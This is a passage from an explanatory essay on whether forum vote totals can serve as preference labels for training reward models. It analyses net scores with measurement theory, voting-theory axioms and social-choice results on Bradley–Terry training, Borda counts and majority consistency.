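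VPO and logarithmic labels are closely related. With c = 1, a Bradley–Terry model reproduces VPO's probabilities exactly if each response has a reward of ln(v + 1), where ln is the natural logarithm. Liu and colleagues' label is the same function in a different unit, applied to upvotes. Both methods therefore assume that the ratio of two vote totals determines how often readers would choose one answer over the other. VPO assumes that an answer with twice the votes wins about two-thirds of the time when the totals are large. Logarithmic labels require a weaker assumption because a developer can choose the unit afterwards, but every doubling of the votes must still represent the same increase in preference.

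Nothing about voting guarantees this. Taking logarithms turns the net score from a product of exposure, turnout and margin of approval into a sum, but all three remain. An answer that reached ten times as many readers as its rival gains about 3.3 points on the log₂ scale, and the model cannot separate those points from points gained by being better.

Liu and colleagues also rescaled the labels to run from 0 to 1 within each question. This removes most of the remaining effect of traffic, but the top answer gets a 1 whether it won by a little or a lot. Their model picked the answer with more upvotes in 56.9% of test pairs, almost the same as 56.8% for a larger model trained on pairs from ELI5. Since the test used upvotes to decide the right answer, it can't show which kind of label is closer to people's preferences.

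### Preference or popularity

Even a perfect ratio scale could measure the wrong thing. For example, the number of vowels in an answer is on as good a scale as the number of votes. A developer also needs construct validity, which means that a measure tracks the quality it is meant to track.

Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the problem with a kitchen scale. A shopper trusts the pointer because someone has checked it against a proper measurement of weight. Suppes and Zinnes complain that psychologists often use instruments that nobody has checked in this way, such as mental tests and questionnaires. Anyone can count the correct answers on a test exactly, but the only justification for using that count is that it predicts something important, such as success in college. A net score is also exact but unchecked, so it too can be justified only by what it predicts.

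To check whether net scores measure preference, a developer needs a measure of preference that doesn't depend on the votes, such as the choices of people who see two answers side by side without their scores. Glenski and colleagues found that choices of this kind agreed with the votes 68% of the time, which is clearly better than chance. But widely viewed images may also tend to be good ones, so view counts alone might match people's choices nearly as often. To show that votes measure preference, a developer would have to find that the net score predicts people's choices better than view counts do, especially among items with the same number of views.

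Experiments could separate preference from popularity more directly. If researchers show the same answers to similar readers but vary the answers' positions on the page, scores that measure preference should rank them in roughly the same order. If they keep the positions fixed and insert a serious mistake into one answer, its score should fall. If scores change with position but not with the mistake, they measure popularity. Researchers could also treat preference as an unknown quantity in a model of how votes arise, and estimate it along with exposure instead of reading it directly from the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* calls this approach model-based. Its estimate of preference would need the same checks.

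Cho and colleagues give an example of why Reddit scores may be a poor guide to which answer is better. In response to a question about why the same water feels like a different temperature on the body than on the head, a brief comment about nerves, with a suggestion to google "human homunculus", scored 21. A fuller explanation about hair absorbing heat scored 9. Cho and colleagues describe the comment about nerves as engaging but not a clear answer, and suspect that such comments often collect many upvotes on Reddit. VPO still assigns a 69% chance that the comment about nerves is better.

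Liu and colleagues found some evidence on the other side. They trained their main scorer on pairs of forum answers ranked by upvotes, used it to pick the best of several generated answers, and asked 15 people with master's-level education to rate the results. Average correctness, on a scale from 0 to 3, rose from 2.76 without the scorer to 2.81 with it, and fluency and truthfulness also improved slightly. Votes evidently contain some information about quality. But the scorer had earlier favored longer answers over better ones, and Liu and colleagues had shortened the long answers in its training data to compensate. They compared the scorer only with using no scorer at all, so a model trained to predict view counts might have done as well.

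## Net score as a voting rule

Another way to judge net scores is to apply voting theory and treat a thread as an election. The answers are the candidates, every reader has a ballot, and the answer with the most upvotes minus downvotes wins. Felsenthal (1989), in *On combining approval with disapproval voting*, compares this rule with ordinary approval voting, in which people can vote for as many candidates as they like but can't vote against any. The name "combined approval voting" comes from that comparison. Hillinger (2005), in *The Case for Utilitarian Voting*, calls the same rule evaluative voting, with scores of −1, 0 and 1. Alcantud and Laruelle (2016), in *Dis&approval voting*, call it dis&approval voting and cite the thumbs up and down on Yahoo! Answers as a sign that people can use it easily.

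A developer who labels the higher-scoring of two answers "preferred" is applying this rule to a two-candidate election. Theorists have worked out which assumptions lead to the rule and when its winner is also the majority's choice. However, they were considering ballots, which differ from forum votes in important ways.

### Three axioms

In Alcantud and Laruelle's setting, every voter gets the same fixed list of candidates and marks each one "in favor" (+1), "against" (−1) or neither (0). The ballot warns voters that a blank counts as 0. A voting rule takes all the ballots, ignores who cast them, and returns the winner, or several winners if there is a tie. Alcantud and Laruelle prove that choosing the highest net score is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

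- Faithfulness applies when there is only one voter. The candidates that this voter approves of win. If the voter approves of none, the candidates marked 0 win, and if the voter disapproves of all of them, they all tie.
- Consistency applies when two separate groups vote on the same candidates. If some candidates win in both groups, exactly those candidates win when the groups vote together.
- Compensation applies when every candidate has as many approvals as disapprovals. All the candidates then tie, even if one has 500 of each and another has no votes at all.

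Faithfulness and consistency are hard to object to in an ordinary election. Compensation is more debatable, and Alcantud and Laruelle show how much depends on it by scoring candidates with 2 × upvotes − downvotes instead. This rule satisfies faithfulness and consistency. It also satisfies a weaker version of compensation, under which candidates tie if they all have the same number of upvotes and the same number of downvotes. But it can choose a different winner. In their example, six people vote on two candidates:

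| Candidate | Up | Down | Blank | Up − down | 2 × up − down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Under the alternative rule, an upvote and a downvote together are worth a point, so the second candidate wins by being controversial. Compensation rules this out by requiring each downvote to cancel exactly one upvote. Alcantud and Laruelle compare it to "pairing" in the British, Australian and Canadian parliaments, where two members from opposing parties agree to miss a vote. Under the net score, two voters with exactly opposite opinions can both stay home without changing the result.

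A downvote shouldn't necessarily cancel exactly one upvote. People who downvote an answer on Stack Overflow despite the penalty probably feel more strongly than the average upvoter. A site could reasonably count their downvotes double, and the resulting score, upvotes − 2 × downvotes, also satisfies faithfulness and consistency.

A common complaint about net scores, made in a post on the blog EFavDB, is that an item with 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes ties with an item that has 20 upvotes and no downvotes. The theorem shows that this tie follows from the three axioms, so anyone who thinks it's wrong must reject at least one of them.

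### Why only the net score fits

Alcantud and Laruelle first prove a lemma that if a rule satisfies consistency and compensation, the winner depends only on how many upvotes and downvotes each candidate has. It doesn't matter how many blanks there are, or which votes were on the same ballot.

To see why, suppose each candidate has the same totals in two elections, P and Q. Let R be a copy of P's ballots with every vote reversed. In P and R together, every candidate has as many upvotes as downvotes, so by compensation they all tie. The same is true of Q and R together. By consistency, adding the tied ballots of Q and R to P leaves P's winners unchanged. Adding P and R to Q likewise leaves Q's winners unchanged. Both additions produce the same combined election, so P and Q must have the same winners.

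An example shows how the rest of the proof works. Suppose four people vote on two answers. A gets 3 upvotes and 1 downvote, for a net score of +2. B gets 1 upvote and 3 blanks, for a net score of +1. Any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose A, for the following reasons.

1. Count every ballot twice. By consistency, the winner stays the same. A now has 6 upvotes and 2 downvotes, and B has 2 upvotes and 6 blanks.
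2. Add 3 upvotes and 3 downvotes to B. On their own these would produce a tie, by compensation, so the winner still doesn't change. B now has 5 upvotes and 3 downvotes, which makes eight votes for each answer.
3. Use the lemma to ignore the blanks and rearrange the votes onto eight full ballots. Five ballots approve of both answers, one approves only of A, and two disapprove of both.
4. Remove the two ballots that disapprove of both. Each would produce a tie on its own, by faithfulness, so removing them has no effect.
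5. Look at the six ballots that are left. By faithfulness, A wins or ties for first on each of them, but B does so on only five. By consistency, A is the only winner.

Alcantud and Laruelle's general proof works the same way. They turn the candidates' blanks into equal numbers of upvotes and downvotes, remove the disapproval that all candidates share, and show that the candidate with the highest net score has no disapprovals left.

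### Blank ballots and unseen posts

According to the lemma, people who are indifferent, abstain or don't know enough to judge don't affect the result. Alcantud and Laruelle treat a voter who doesn't show up the same as one who hands in a blank ballot. This is reasonable in their setting, because all the voters saw the same list and knew what a blank would mean.

On a forum, a blank can also mean that the person never saw the item, and each item has its own set of potential voters. The theorem still applies to the arithmetic if we record every unseen item as a 0, but faithfulness becomes much less plausible. Suppose a thread's only voter upvotes answer A and leaves before anyone posts answer B. Faithfulness requires A to win, or B to win if the voter had downvoted A. In an election, we could say that the voter had considered B and was neutral about it, but this voter has no opinion of B. If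 a thousand people do the same thing, A leads by 1,000 over an answer none of them read.

No rule that satisfies consistency and compensation can correct for this, because the lemma implies that its result can't depend on the number of blanks. The ballot would have to record "saw it and didn't vote" separately from "never saw it".

Laraki and Varloot (2023), in *Grading and ranking a large number of candidates*, distinguish between reasons for a missing grade when there are too many candidates for anyone to grade them all, as with hotels, drivers and conference papers. In their model, a person may have had no right to grade the candidate, returned a blank vote, or ignored the request. A developer can't sort readers this way using forum data. Even a perfect view count gives only the number of people who saw an answer, not whether they also saw its rival.

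Alcantud and Laruelle mention another attractive property, which is that removing a losing candidate doesn't change the winner if all the other votes stay the same. This property probably fails on forums. When a moderator removes an answer from the middle of a page, the answers below it move up and more people see them, which changes the votes they go on to receive.

### How the net score can overrule a majority

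Even with a fixed list and full attention, the highest net score can go to an item that most voters like less. Suppose five people vote on two answers:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | +1 | 0 |
| Each of two voters | −1 | +1 |
| Net score | +1 | +2 |

A wins the pairwise majority by 3 to 2, but B wins on net score by 2 to 1.

A's lead over B in net score is the sum of each voter's mark for A minus their mark for B. A's three supporters each put A one step above B, which adds 3 to the lead in total, and B's two supporters each put B two steps above A, which subtracts 4. A majority vote counts each voter once, regardless of the size of the gap.

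El Ouafdi, Lepelley and Smaoui (2020), in *On the Condorcet efficiency of evaluative voting*, use the same example but add a third candidate whom everyone puts last and replace the marks +1, 0 and −1 with 2, 1 and 0. If everyone marks every candidate, the new marks add the same amount to every total, so the winner stays the same. But they may change how people vote. Alcantud and Laruelle cite evidence that voters give the lowest mark less often when it is −1 than when it is 0.

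With three candidates, the rule can even choose one that would lose a majority vote against each of the others. For example, if two voters give B +1 and both A and C −1, while three voters give B −1 and both A and C 0, B's net score is −1 and A and C each have −2. B wins, although three of the five voters prefer both A and C to B.

El Ouafdi and colleagues calculated how often such disagreements occur with three candidates and a very large electorate. They excluded voters who give all three candidates the same mark, which leaves 24 ways to mark them. They assumed that people vote sincerely and that every possible split of the electorate among those 24 ways is equally likely. In this model, one candidate beats both of the others by a majority about 97% of the time. When there is such a candidate, the net score chooses that candidate 86.5% of the time and approval voting does so 91.5% of the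 time. When one candidate loses to both of the others, the net score does not choose that candidate 99% of the time.

These percentages depend on the model, and nobody would expect votes in a Reddit thread to follow it. Earlier simulations by two of the same researchers, under different assumptions, put the net score slightly ahead of approval voting. Still, the calculations show that disagreement with the majority isn't a rare result that depends on carefully chosen numbers.

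Whether B's win over A is a mistake depends on what the developer means by "preference". If the wider gaps reflect stronger feelings, B may help people more. A more basic problem on a forum is that A's three supporters may not have voted on B because they hadn't read it. In that case, only two people compared the answers, and both chose B. If all three had read B, they might have upvoted it too, or liked it better than A, so the votes are consistent with a majority for either answer.

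### When the two rules agree

Part of the disagreement comes from voters using the marks differently. In El Ouafdi and colleagues' model, when every voter uses only two of the three marks, approval voting always picks the majority winner, but the net score picks it only about 85% of the time. The two marks are two points apart for voters who use +1 and −1, but only one point apart for those who use 0 and one of the extremes.

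The net score and the pairwise majority always agree if everyone votes up or down on every item and is indifferent between any two items to which they gave the same vote.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any two items A and B, let p be the number of people who upvote A and downvote B, and let q be the number who do the opposite. Let r be the number who upvote both and s the number who downvote both. Then

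net score of A = (p + r) − (q + s)

net score of B = (q + r) − (p + s)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

A's lead = 2(p − q)

Under the second condition, p people prefer A, q people prefer B, and everyone else is indifferent. So A has the higher net score exactly when more people prefer A to B than B to A. This holds for every pair, so the two rules give the same ranking, and the majority's preferences can't form a cycle.

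Forums are far from meeting the first condition, because most readers don't vote. A site could get around this by counting only the people who voted on both answers, for whom the same formula holds. But a developer would need each user's votes, which the public totals don't include.

The second condition may be the more serious problem, because it can fail even when turnout is perfect. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2011), in *Social choice rules driven by propositional logic*, give an example with 26 voters who rank three options and also approve or disapprove of each one:

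| Voters | Ranking | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | a, b, c | All three |
| 4 | b, a, c | All three |
| 8 | b, a, c | Only b |
| 9 | c, a, b | Only c |

Majorities prefer a to b by 14 to 12, a to c by 17 to 9, and b to c by 17 to 9, so the majority order is a, b, c. The net scores are −8 for a, +8 for b and +10 for c, so ranking by net score reverses that order.

Under the formula, the nine people who approved of everything have no effect on any lead, even though they ranked c last, because they gave all three options the same vote. Of the rest, eight upvoted only b and nine upvoted only c. Only the nine who approved of everything upvoted a, although 21 of the 26 voters ranked it second. Camps and colleagues ask which option should win in such a case. Under their own method, which adjusts the counts until they are logically consistent, b wins.

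Something similar could easily happen in a thread with several good answers. A reader who finds three of them useful may upvote all three, and the votes won't show which one the reader liked best. A reward model most needs to learn these preferences among good answers to choose between two decent responses.

### Adding or averaging

When different people vote on different items, a developer has to decide whether to add up the votes or average them. With votes of +1 and −1, ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by approval share.

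In *Voting with Evaluations*, Macé (2015) considers voters who grade each candidate on a scale with any finite number of steps, and proves that adding up equally spaced grades is the only method that satisfies two conditions. The first is that A ranks above B if no voter grades A below B and at least one grades A higher. The second extends compensation to longer scales: a candidate's position doesn't change if one voter raises their grade for the candidate by a step and another lowers theirs by a step.

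Macé's approach gives a reason to prefer adding grades over some other methods, such as comparing median grades. When grades are added, a voter who gives two candidates the same grade can't affect which of them is ahead, but with medians that voter can. Suppose A receives Good, Poor and Excellent from three voters, and B receives Very Good, Very Poor and Excellent. B has the higher median. If the third voter gives both candidates the lowest grade instead of Excellent, A has the higher median.

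But in Macé's model, every voter grades every candidate. The sum and the average produce the same ranking because each sum is divided by the same number of voters. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a developer should use the sum or the average when 400 people voted on one answer and 50 on another.

Consistency does count against the average. Suppose two communities vote on the same two answers:

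| | A | B | Higher approval share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First community | 1 up, 0 down | 9 up, 1 down | A, by 100% to 90% |
| Second community | 3 up, 7 down | 0 up, 1 down | A, by 30% to 0% |
| Both together | 4 up, 7 down | 9 up, 2 down | B, by 82% to 36% |

A has the higher approval share in each community, but B has the higher share overall. This reversal is Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. It is possible only because the two answers got their votes from the communities in different proportions. The net score favors B in each community and overall.

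Averages also favor items that hardly anyone has rated. *Why the "quorum rule"*, a page on a site that campaigns for scoring candidates on a numerical scale, warns that an unknown write-in candidate with a single enthusiastic vote could always win an election decided by average score. The site's solution is a quorum, a minimum level of support or response that a candidate needs to win. STAR Voting, which promotes a rival system, counts blanks as zeros for much the same reason. If a forum ranked answers by approval share, an answer with one upvote and no downvotes (100%) would beat an answer with 900 upvotes and 100 downvotes (90%).

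The case for averaging is that people who voted can stand in for those who didn't. *Blanks (Xs)*, from the same campaigning site, gives the example of someone who rolls 5,000 dice and wants to know the total, but can see only 1,000 because the rest rolled under the couch. If the visible dice average 3.5, the sensible estimate is 17,500. Counting the hidden dice as zeros would give 3,500. The estimate works because whether a die is hidden doesn't depend on the number it shows. Forum users choose whether to vote, so those who do may not be representative.

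Random assignment would make the voters on each item more like a random sample of all voters. Laraki and Varloot describe how LaPrimaire.org, a French project to nominate a citizen for the 2017 presidential election, asked each voter to evaluate five of its 12 candidates, chosen at random. Each candidate received between 4,372 and 4,513 evaluations. With numbers that close, it would hardly matter whether the organizers added or averaged the scores, unless the race was very tight.

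When voters aren't randomly assigned to candidates, Laraki and Varloot propose filling in some of the missing grades with estimates based on what is known about the voter and the candidate. Their method then picks the grade at a fixed position in the resulting list, such as the middle. This reduces the disadvantage of a candidate who gets severe graders. A platform could try this with its private voting records, but a developer who has only vote totals can't.

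A third option, between these two, is to divide the net score by the number of people who saw the item. This counts viewers who didn't vote as 0, as in Alcantud and Laruelle's theorem, but leaves out people who never saw the item. The earlier Post A, with a net score of +80 from 20,000 viewers, gets 0.4 points per 100 viewers, while Post B, with +40 from 1,000 viewers, gets 4. If a developer has no view counts, adding is defensible when the answers appeared at about the same time on a short page, since most readers probably saw them all. If one answer was posted two years after the others, the approval share is likely to be the better guide, as long as that answer has more than a handful of votes.

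### Voting to influence the result

People can also vote strategically rather than sincerely, choosing whatever vote is most likely to produce the result they want. Felsenthal argued that under combined approval voting, a voter who could decide the election will never abstain on any candidate. Someone who prefers A to B and cares only about which of them wins has no reason to leave B at 0, because a vote against B can only help A. Felsenthal also found that the winner is the same as under approval voting if all voters use their dominant strategies, which are those that serve them at least as well as any other no matter how everyone else votes.

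Alcantud and Laruelle call the conclusion about abstaining controversial. They cite a field experiment during a French presidential election in which people abstained on some candidates when the ballot let them, and suggest that these people may have preferred giving no opinion to giving a random or false one. Macé adds that many participants in an experiment at the 2012 election used intermediate grades, and that people often vote to express their views rather than to affect the outcome. Felsenthal also noted that some voters may get psychological satisfaction from voting against a candidate. In *Some regrettable grading scale effects under different versions of evaluative voting* (2020), Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon observe that many voters seem to appreciate the freedom of expression that alternative voting rules give them.

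Forum users abstain far more than any of these voters. This doesn't refute Felsenthal's argument, which is about people whose votes could decide the result and leaves out the effort and penalties that voting can involve.

With only two items, strategic voting would make the net score agree with the majority. Macé points out that a strategic voter choosing between two candidates gives the favorite the highest grade and the other the lowest. If the five voters in the earlier example did this, three would upvote A and downvote B, and two would do the opposite. A would score +1 and B would score −1, so the majority's choice would win. This agreement isn't guaranteed with more items. Camps and colleagues' 26 voters all voted up or down on every item, and the net scores still reversed the majority's order.

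Forum users may instead want to move an item's score towards the level they think it deserves. Laraki and Varloot assume that voters have this kind of goal, and describe averages as easy to manipulate. Suppose four people give a hotel 3 out of 5 and a fifth thinks it deserves 4. An honest grade makes the average 3.2, but a grade of 5 makes it 3.4, which is closer to what the fifth person wants. The median is 3 in both cases.

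The net score can misrepresent which comments readers prefer. A reader who thinks a comment is good, but not good enough for its score of +400, may downvote it to lower the score. A developer who builds preference pairs from the totals would count that vote against the comment, even if the reader liked it better than every other comment in the thread.

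## What a reward model learns from vote-based pairs

A reward model gives each answer a single number, so training has to combine the opinions of people who disagree. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe loss functions as implicit aggregation rules, which means a developer who picks a loss function also picks a voting rule. Theorists have identified that rule for labels from individual people. With vote-based pairs, the website combines the voters' opinions before training starts, and the result is different.

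### Individual comparisons and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't part of the model's input, such as the identity of the person judging. The paper proves that when a developer pools comparisons from many annotators and gives the model only the texts and labels, Bradley–Terry training ranks items by Borda count. An item's Borda count is how often people prefer it to the other items, averaged over people and items.

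The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of items, and a model that can assign any reward to any item. The published proof works by contradiction, but there is also a direct argument:

1. For each pair, raising A's reward slightly changes the loss in proportion to the model's probability that A wins minus the share of people who actually prefer A.
2. At the best fit, these differences add up to zero over all of A's opponents. The model therefore predicts the right total number of wins for every item, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.
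3. If A has a higher reward than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against every third item, and a better than even chance against B. A's predicted total is therefore higher than B's.
4. Since the predicted totals are correct, A also has more actual wins. The order of the rewards is the order of the wins, which is the Borda order.

An example from the same paper shows how this can overrule a majority. Here it is with 100 readers, and with numbers for how much each answer benefits them:

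| Readers | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |

If every reader compares every pair, A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C by 90 to 10. A then has 120 wins, B has 130 and C has 50, so B gets the highest reward. The fitted model gives A about a 46% chance of beating B, although 60% of readers prefer A. A also has by far the highest average benefit.

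Without C, A would win instead of B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) has a simpler case, in which two people rank red above green above blue and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 pairwise wins, blue 6 and green 2. Green is nobody's favorite, but if the developer leaves it out, blue beats red 3 to 2. The ranking of two answers can therefore depend on which other answers are in the dataset.

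Annotators can exploit this. If A's 60 supporters pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 130 wins to 70, and A would come first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda count does match the order of average benefit if people's deviations from each item's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every item, under a mild condition on that distribution. In the example, A is much more divisive than B or C, so the deviations do not follow the same distribution.

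They also prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit from data on who preferred what. Suppose A is worth 0 to everyone. If half the readers gain 3 from B and the other half lose 1, B is better on average. If half gain 1 and the other half lose 3, B is worse on average. Either way, half the readers prefer B, so the comparisons look the same.

### One verdict per pair

In the example with 100 readers, each pair of answers has 100 labels, which can disagree, while a pair built from net scores has only one label, however far apart the scores are.

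In effect, a single voter who ranks the answers by net score has replaced the crowd. If the developer uses every pair in a thread equally often, the Borda theorem still applies. But the Borda count of a single ranking gives that same ranking, so the best a model can do on the thread is to reproduce the order of the net scores, regardless of how the readers would have compared the answers.

In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) use a similar fact to defend standard practice. They ask why RLHF works well if it ranks by Borda count, and point out that developers usually have only one person label each pair. An item that wins all its comparisons then has more wins than any other, so it gets the highest reward. Assuming one label per pair, they prove that RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency (an item that beats every other by a majority comes first) and pairwise majority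 consistency (if the majority verdicts form a ranking, the model reproduces it).

But each of these majorities is a single annotator. If the public splits 60–40, there is a 40% chance that the annotator belongs to the minority. The theorem guarantees that the model matches the labels, but a developer still needs some reason to think the labels match the public's preferences.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest collecting several labels for each pair and training on the majority verdict. The model then ranks responses by how many others they beat, a method known as the Copeland rule. In the 100-reader example, A has two majority wins, B one and C none, so A comes first. This resembles training on vote-based pairs, where one label also stands for many people. But Xiao and colleagues assume that every labeler has ranked all the responses, while forum voters may have read only one.

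Majority verdicts can also form a cycle, while net scores can't. Suppose 100 readers have these preferences:

| Readers | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 35 | A, B, C |
| 33 | B, C, A |
| 32 | C, A, B |

Of 100 readers, 67 prefer A to B, 68 prefer B to C and 65 prefer C to A. No set of rewards can represent all three majority preferences. If everyone upvotes only their favorite, the net scores are 35 for A, 33 for B and 32 for C, so the labels put A above B, B above C and A above C. The last label contradicts 65 of the readers, and this can't be detected from the labels. If readers compared each pair directly, A would win 102 comparisons, B 101 and C 97, so the fitted rewards would be almost equal.

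Cycles may be common in long threads. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with just three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows, though the result assumes a model of how preferences arise. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a cycle exists whenever no response beats all the others. Even when there is a cycle, the net scores put one answer first unless there is a tie.

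### What the gap between two rewards means

With vote-based pairs, a gap of 1 between two rewards no longer means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time.

The answers to the earlier question scored 41, 12 and 11, and the three labels from these scores never conflict. A model that could assign the answers any rewards could therefore always reduce the loss by moving the rewards further apart. Developers prevent this by stopping training early or penalizing large rewards. With a penalty on the squares of the rewards, which Siththaranjan and colleagues also consider, the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. The difference in reward between the answers that scored 41 and 12 is then the same as the difference between those that scored 12 and 11.

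A real reward model learns from many threads and has to predict the labels from the text. In a group of pairs that the model can't distinguish from one another, the first answer has the higher net score in some fraction q. The loss on that group is lowest when the model predicts q, which requires the first answer's reward minus the second's to equal ln(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose that answers with working code outscore answers without it in 90% of pairs, usually by a point or two, and that funny answers outscore serious ones in 60% of pairs, often by hundreds of points. The reward gap is ln 9, or about 2.2, for code and ln 1.5, or about 0.4, for humor. The model gives code the larger bonus because code predicts the label more reliably, even though funny answers often win by far more votes.

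Predictability depends on the size of the crowd as well. Imagine a forum where each voter compares A and B and upvotes only the better one, and where 55% of readers prefer A. The table shows how often A would win the label if we could repeat the vote with new readers, and the gap a model would learn from many such pairs:

| Voters | A wins the label | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.2 |
| 101 | About 84% | 1.7 |
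| 1,001 | More than 99.9% | About 7 |

The readers' preferences are the same in every row. A developer who took the last gap at face value would conclude that hardly anyone prefers B, even though 45% of readers do.

Whether this causes trouble depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Best-of-N sampling uses only the order of the rewards. Reinforcement learning weighs the reward against a penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behavior, so an inflated gap between rewards can lead to a larger change than readers' mild preference would justify.

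### When net score, majority and Borda count agree

The earlier proof showed that the net score and the pairwise majority agree if everyone has only two levels of liking and votes up or down on every item. The Borda count also agrees with them under these conditions.

Let n be the number of people, and write S for an item's net score. In that proof, A's lead S_A − S_B came to 2(p − q), where p people prefer A to B and q prefer B to A. If we count each indifferent person as half a vote for each item, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do, the share who prefer A is

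P(A over B) = 1/2 + (p − q)/(2n) = 1/2 + (S_A − S_B)/(4n)

The Borda count is the average of this over all the items that B could be, including A itself. If S̄ is the average net score of all the items, then

Borda count of A = 1/2 + (S_A − S̄)/(4n)

So a higher net score always means a higher Borda count. For example, if ten people vote on three answers and the net scores are +4, 0 and −4, the Borda counts are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. A model trained on individual comparisons and a model trained on net-score pairs would rank these answers in the same order, but the gaps between their rewards would differ.

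When voters have more than two levels of liking, the two models can rank the options in opposite orders. Camps and colleagues' 26 voters each voted up or down on every option, and their net scores put c first, b second and a last. In head-to-head comparisons by the same voters, with the same opinions, a gets 31 wins, b gets 29 and c gets 18, so training on individual comparisons would reverse the net-score ranking.

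The net score sometimes does better than the Borda count. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) describes a "compromise candidate" that is nobody's first choice but has the highest total benefit, and that loses under Borda count. Suppose six readers value A at 1, C at 0.9 and B at 0, while four value B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0. C has a total value of 9, against 6 for A and 4 for B, but in head-to-head comparisons A gets 12 wins, C gets 10 and B gets 8. If the readers upvote whatever they value at 0.5 or more and downvote the rest, C scores +10, A +2 and B −2. C wins the vote here because readers can upvote more than one answer.

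Unequal exposure breaks the agreement even when there are only two levels of liking. Suppose a site has 1,000 readers, 70% of them like A, 60% like B, and everyone votes on each answer they see. If everyone sees both answers, A scores +400 and B scores +200. By the formula above, the share who prefer A, counting ties as half, is 55%. If only 400 typical readers see A while all 1,000 see B, A scores +160 and B is labeled the preferred answer.

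Answer A's margin of approval is 40 points and answer B's is 20, so B gets the preferred label whenever its audience is more than twice as large as A's. This problem doesn't arise when annotators see both answers.

The effect on a reward model depends on whether exposure is correlated with features of the text. Suppose answers like B have more than twice the audience of answers like A in 30% of threads, for reasons unrelated to their content. The model would learn that A wins 70% of the time, so it would still correctly rank A above B. But thorough answers may take longer to write, go up later and reach fewer readers. The model could then learn to give thorough answers lower rewards, and training on more threads would reinforce this bias.

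### When the reward model is too simple

In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) warn that differences between elections and RLHF affect how results from voting theory carry over. An election ranks a fixed list of candidates, while a reward model must also score responses that nobody has judged. It does this using features of the text, so it can't assign every response whatever reward fits best.

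Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest such model, a linear one whose reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. They assume that every voter ranks all the answers and each voter's ranking also comes from a weighted sum. Under these assumptions, Bradley–Terry training can violate pairwise majority consistency. It can even violate Pareto optimality, which requires A to rank above B if everyone prefers A.

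In a version of their example, each answer has two features. Two-thirds of voters want as much of both as possible and weight them equally. The other third want as little as possible of the first feature and don't care about the second. Answer a has feature values (2, 1), b has (1, 1) and c has (0, 0), so the majority ranks them a, b, c from best to worst and the minority ranks them c, b, a.

The best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced because the situation is symmetrical. Since a and b differ only in the first feature, a linear model can produce equal spacing only by giving the second feature a weight of zero. Next, each answer gets a near-copy with very slightly less of the first feature. The copy of c also gains twice that amount of the second feature, and everyone prefers it to c. But the model still gives almost no weight to the second feature, so it ranks the copy below c.

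Training on majority verdicts instead of individual votes helps only partly. Ge and colleagues prove that it restores pairwise majority consistency whenever a linear reward can represent the majority's ranking. But no linear method that uses only the majority verdicts can guarantee Pareto optimality, because a 51–49 verdict looks the same as a unanimous one. Ge and colleagues propose a rule that follows the Copeland order as closely as a linear reward allows while respecting every unanimous preference. To use this rule, a developer would need to know which answer the majority prefers in each pair and which preferences are unanimous, and can't determine either from net scores.

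A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that Pareto optimality can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer of fixed width and limits on its parameters. Each voter in their setting is a principle, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, that compares responses. When Pareto optimality fails, a response can get a higher reward than another that is more helpful and less toxic.

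They explain this as a limited budget. When voters disagree, large rewards in either direction are penalized, so the model can't give much weight to everything. Comparisons that are common, or between very different responses, have the most influence on what it gives weight to. For linear rewards, under suitable assumptions, Hollender and Kraiczy restore Pareto optimality by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions in feature space and making all the differences the same size, though pairwise majority consistency can still fail.

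These theorems show that failures are possible, and Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. With vote-based pairs, however, the labels can violate Pareto optimality before training begins. If everyone likes both answers and prefers A, but more readers see B, B gets the higher net score. Fitting these labels more closely would make a reward model more likely to repeat the mistake.

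### How much average benefit is lost

Knowing that an axiom is violated tells us little about how much the violation matters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this with distortion, which is the highest average benefit a chatbot could achieve divided by the average benefit of the chatbot that training produces, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that people might get only a third of the possible benefit.

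In their model, each user values every response between 0 and 1 and compares randomly drawn pairs. Users sometimes choose the response they value less, and each user's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model. A user who values x at u and y at v chooses x with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(u − v))), so a higher β makes users more reliable. With β = 5, a user who values x at 1 and y at 0 chooses x more than 99% of the time, but a user who values them at 0.6 and 0.4 chooses x only 73% of the time.

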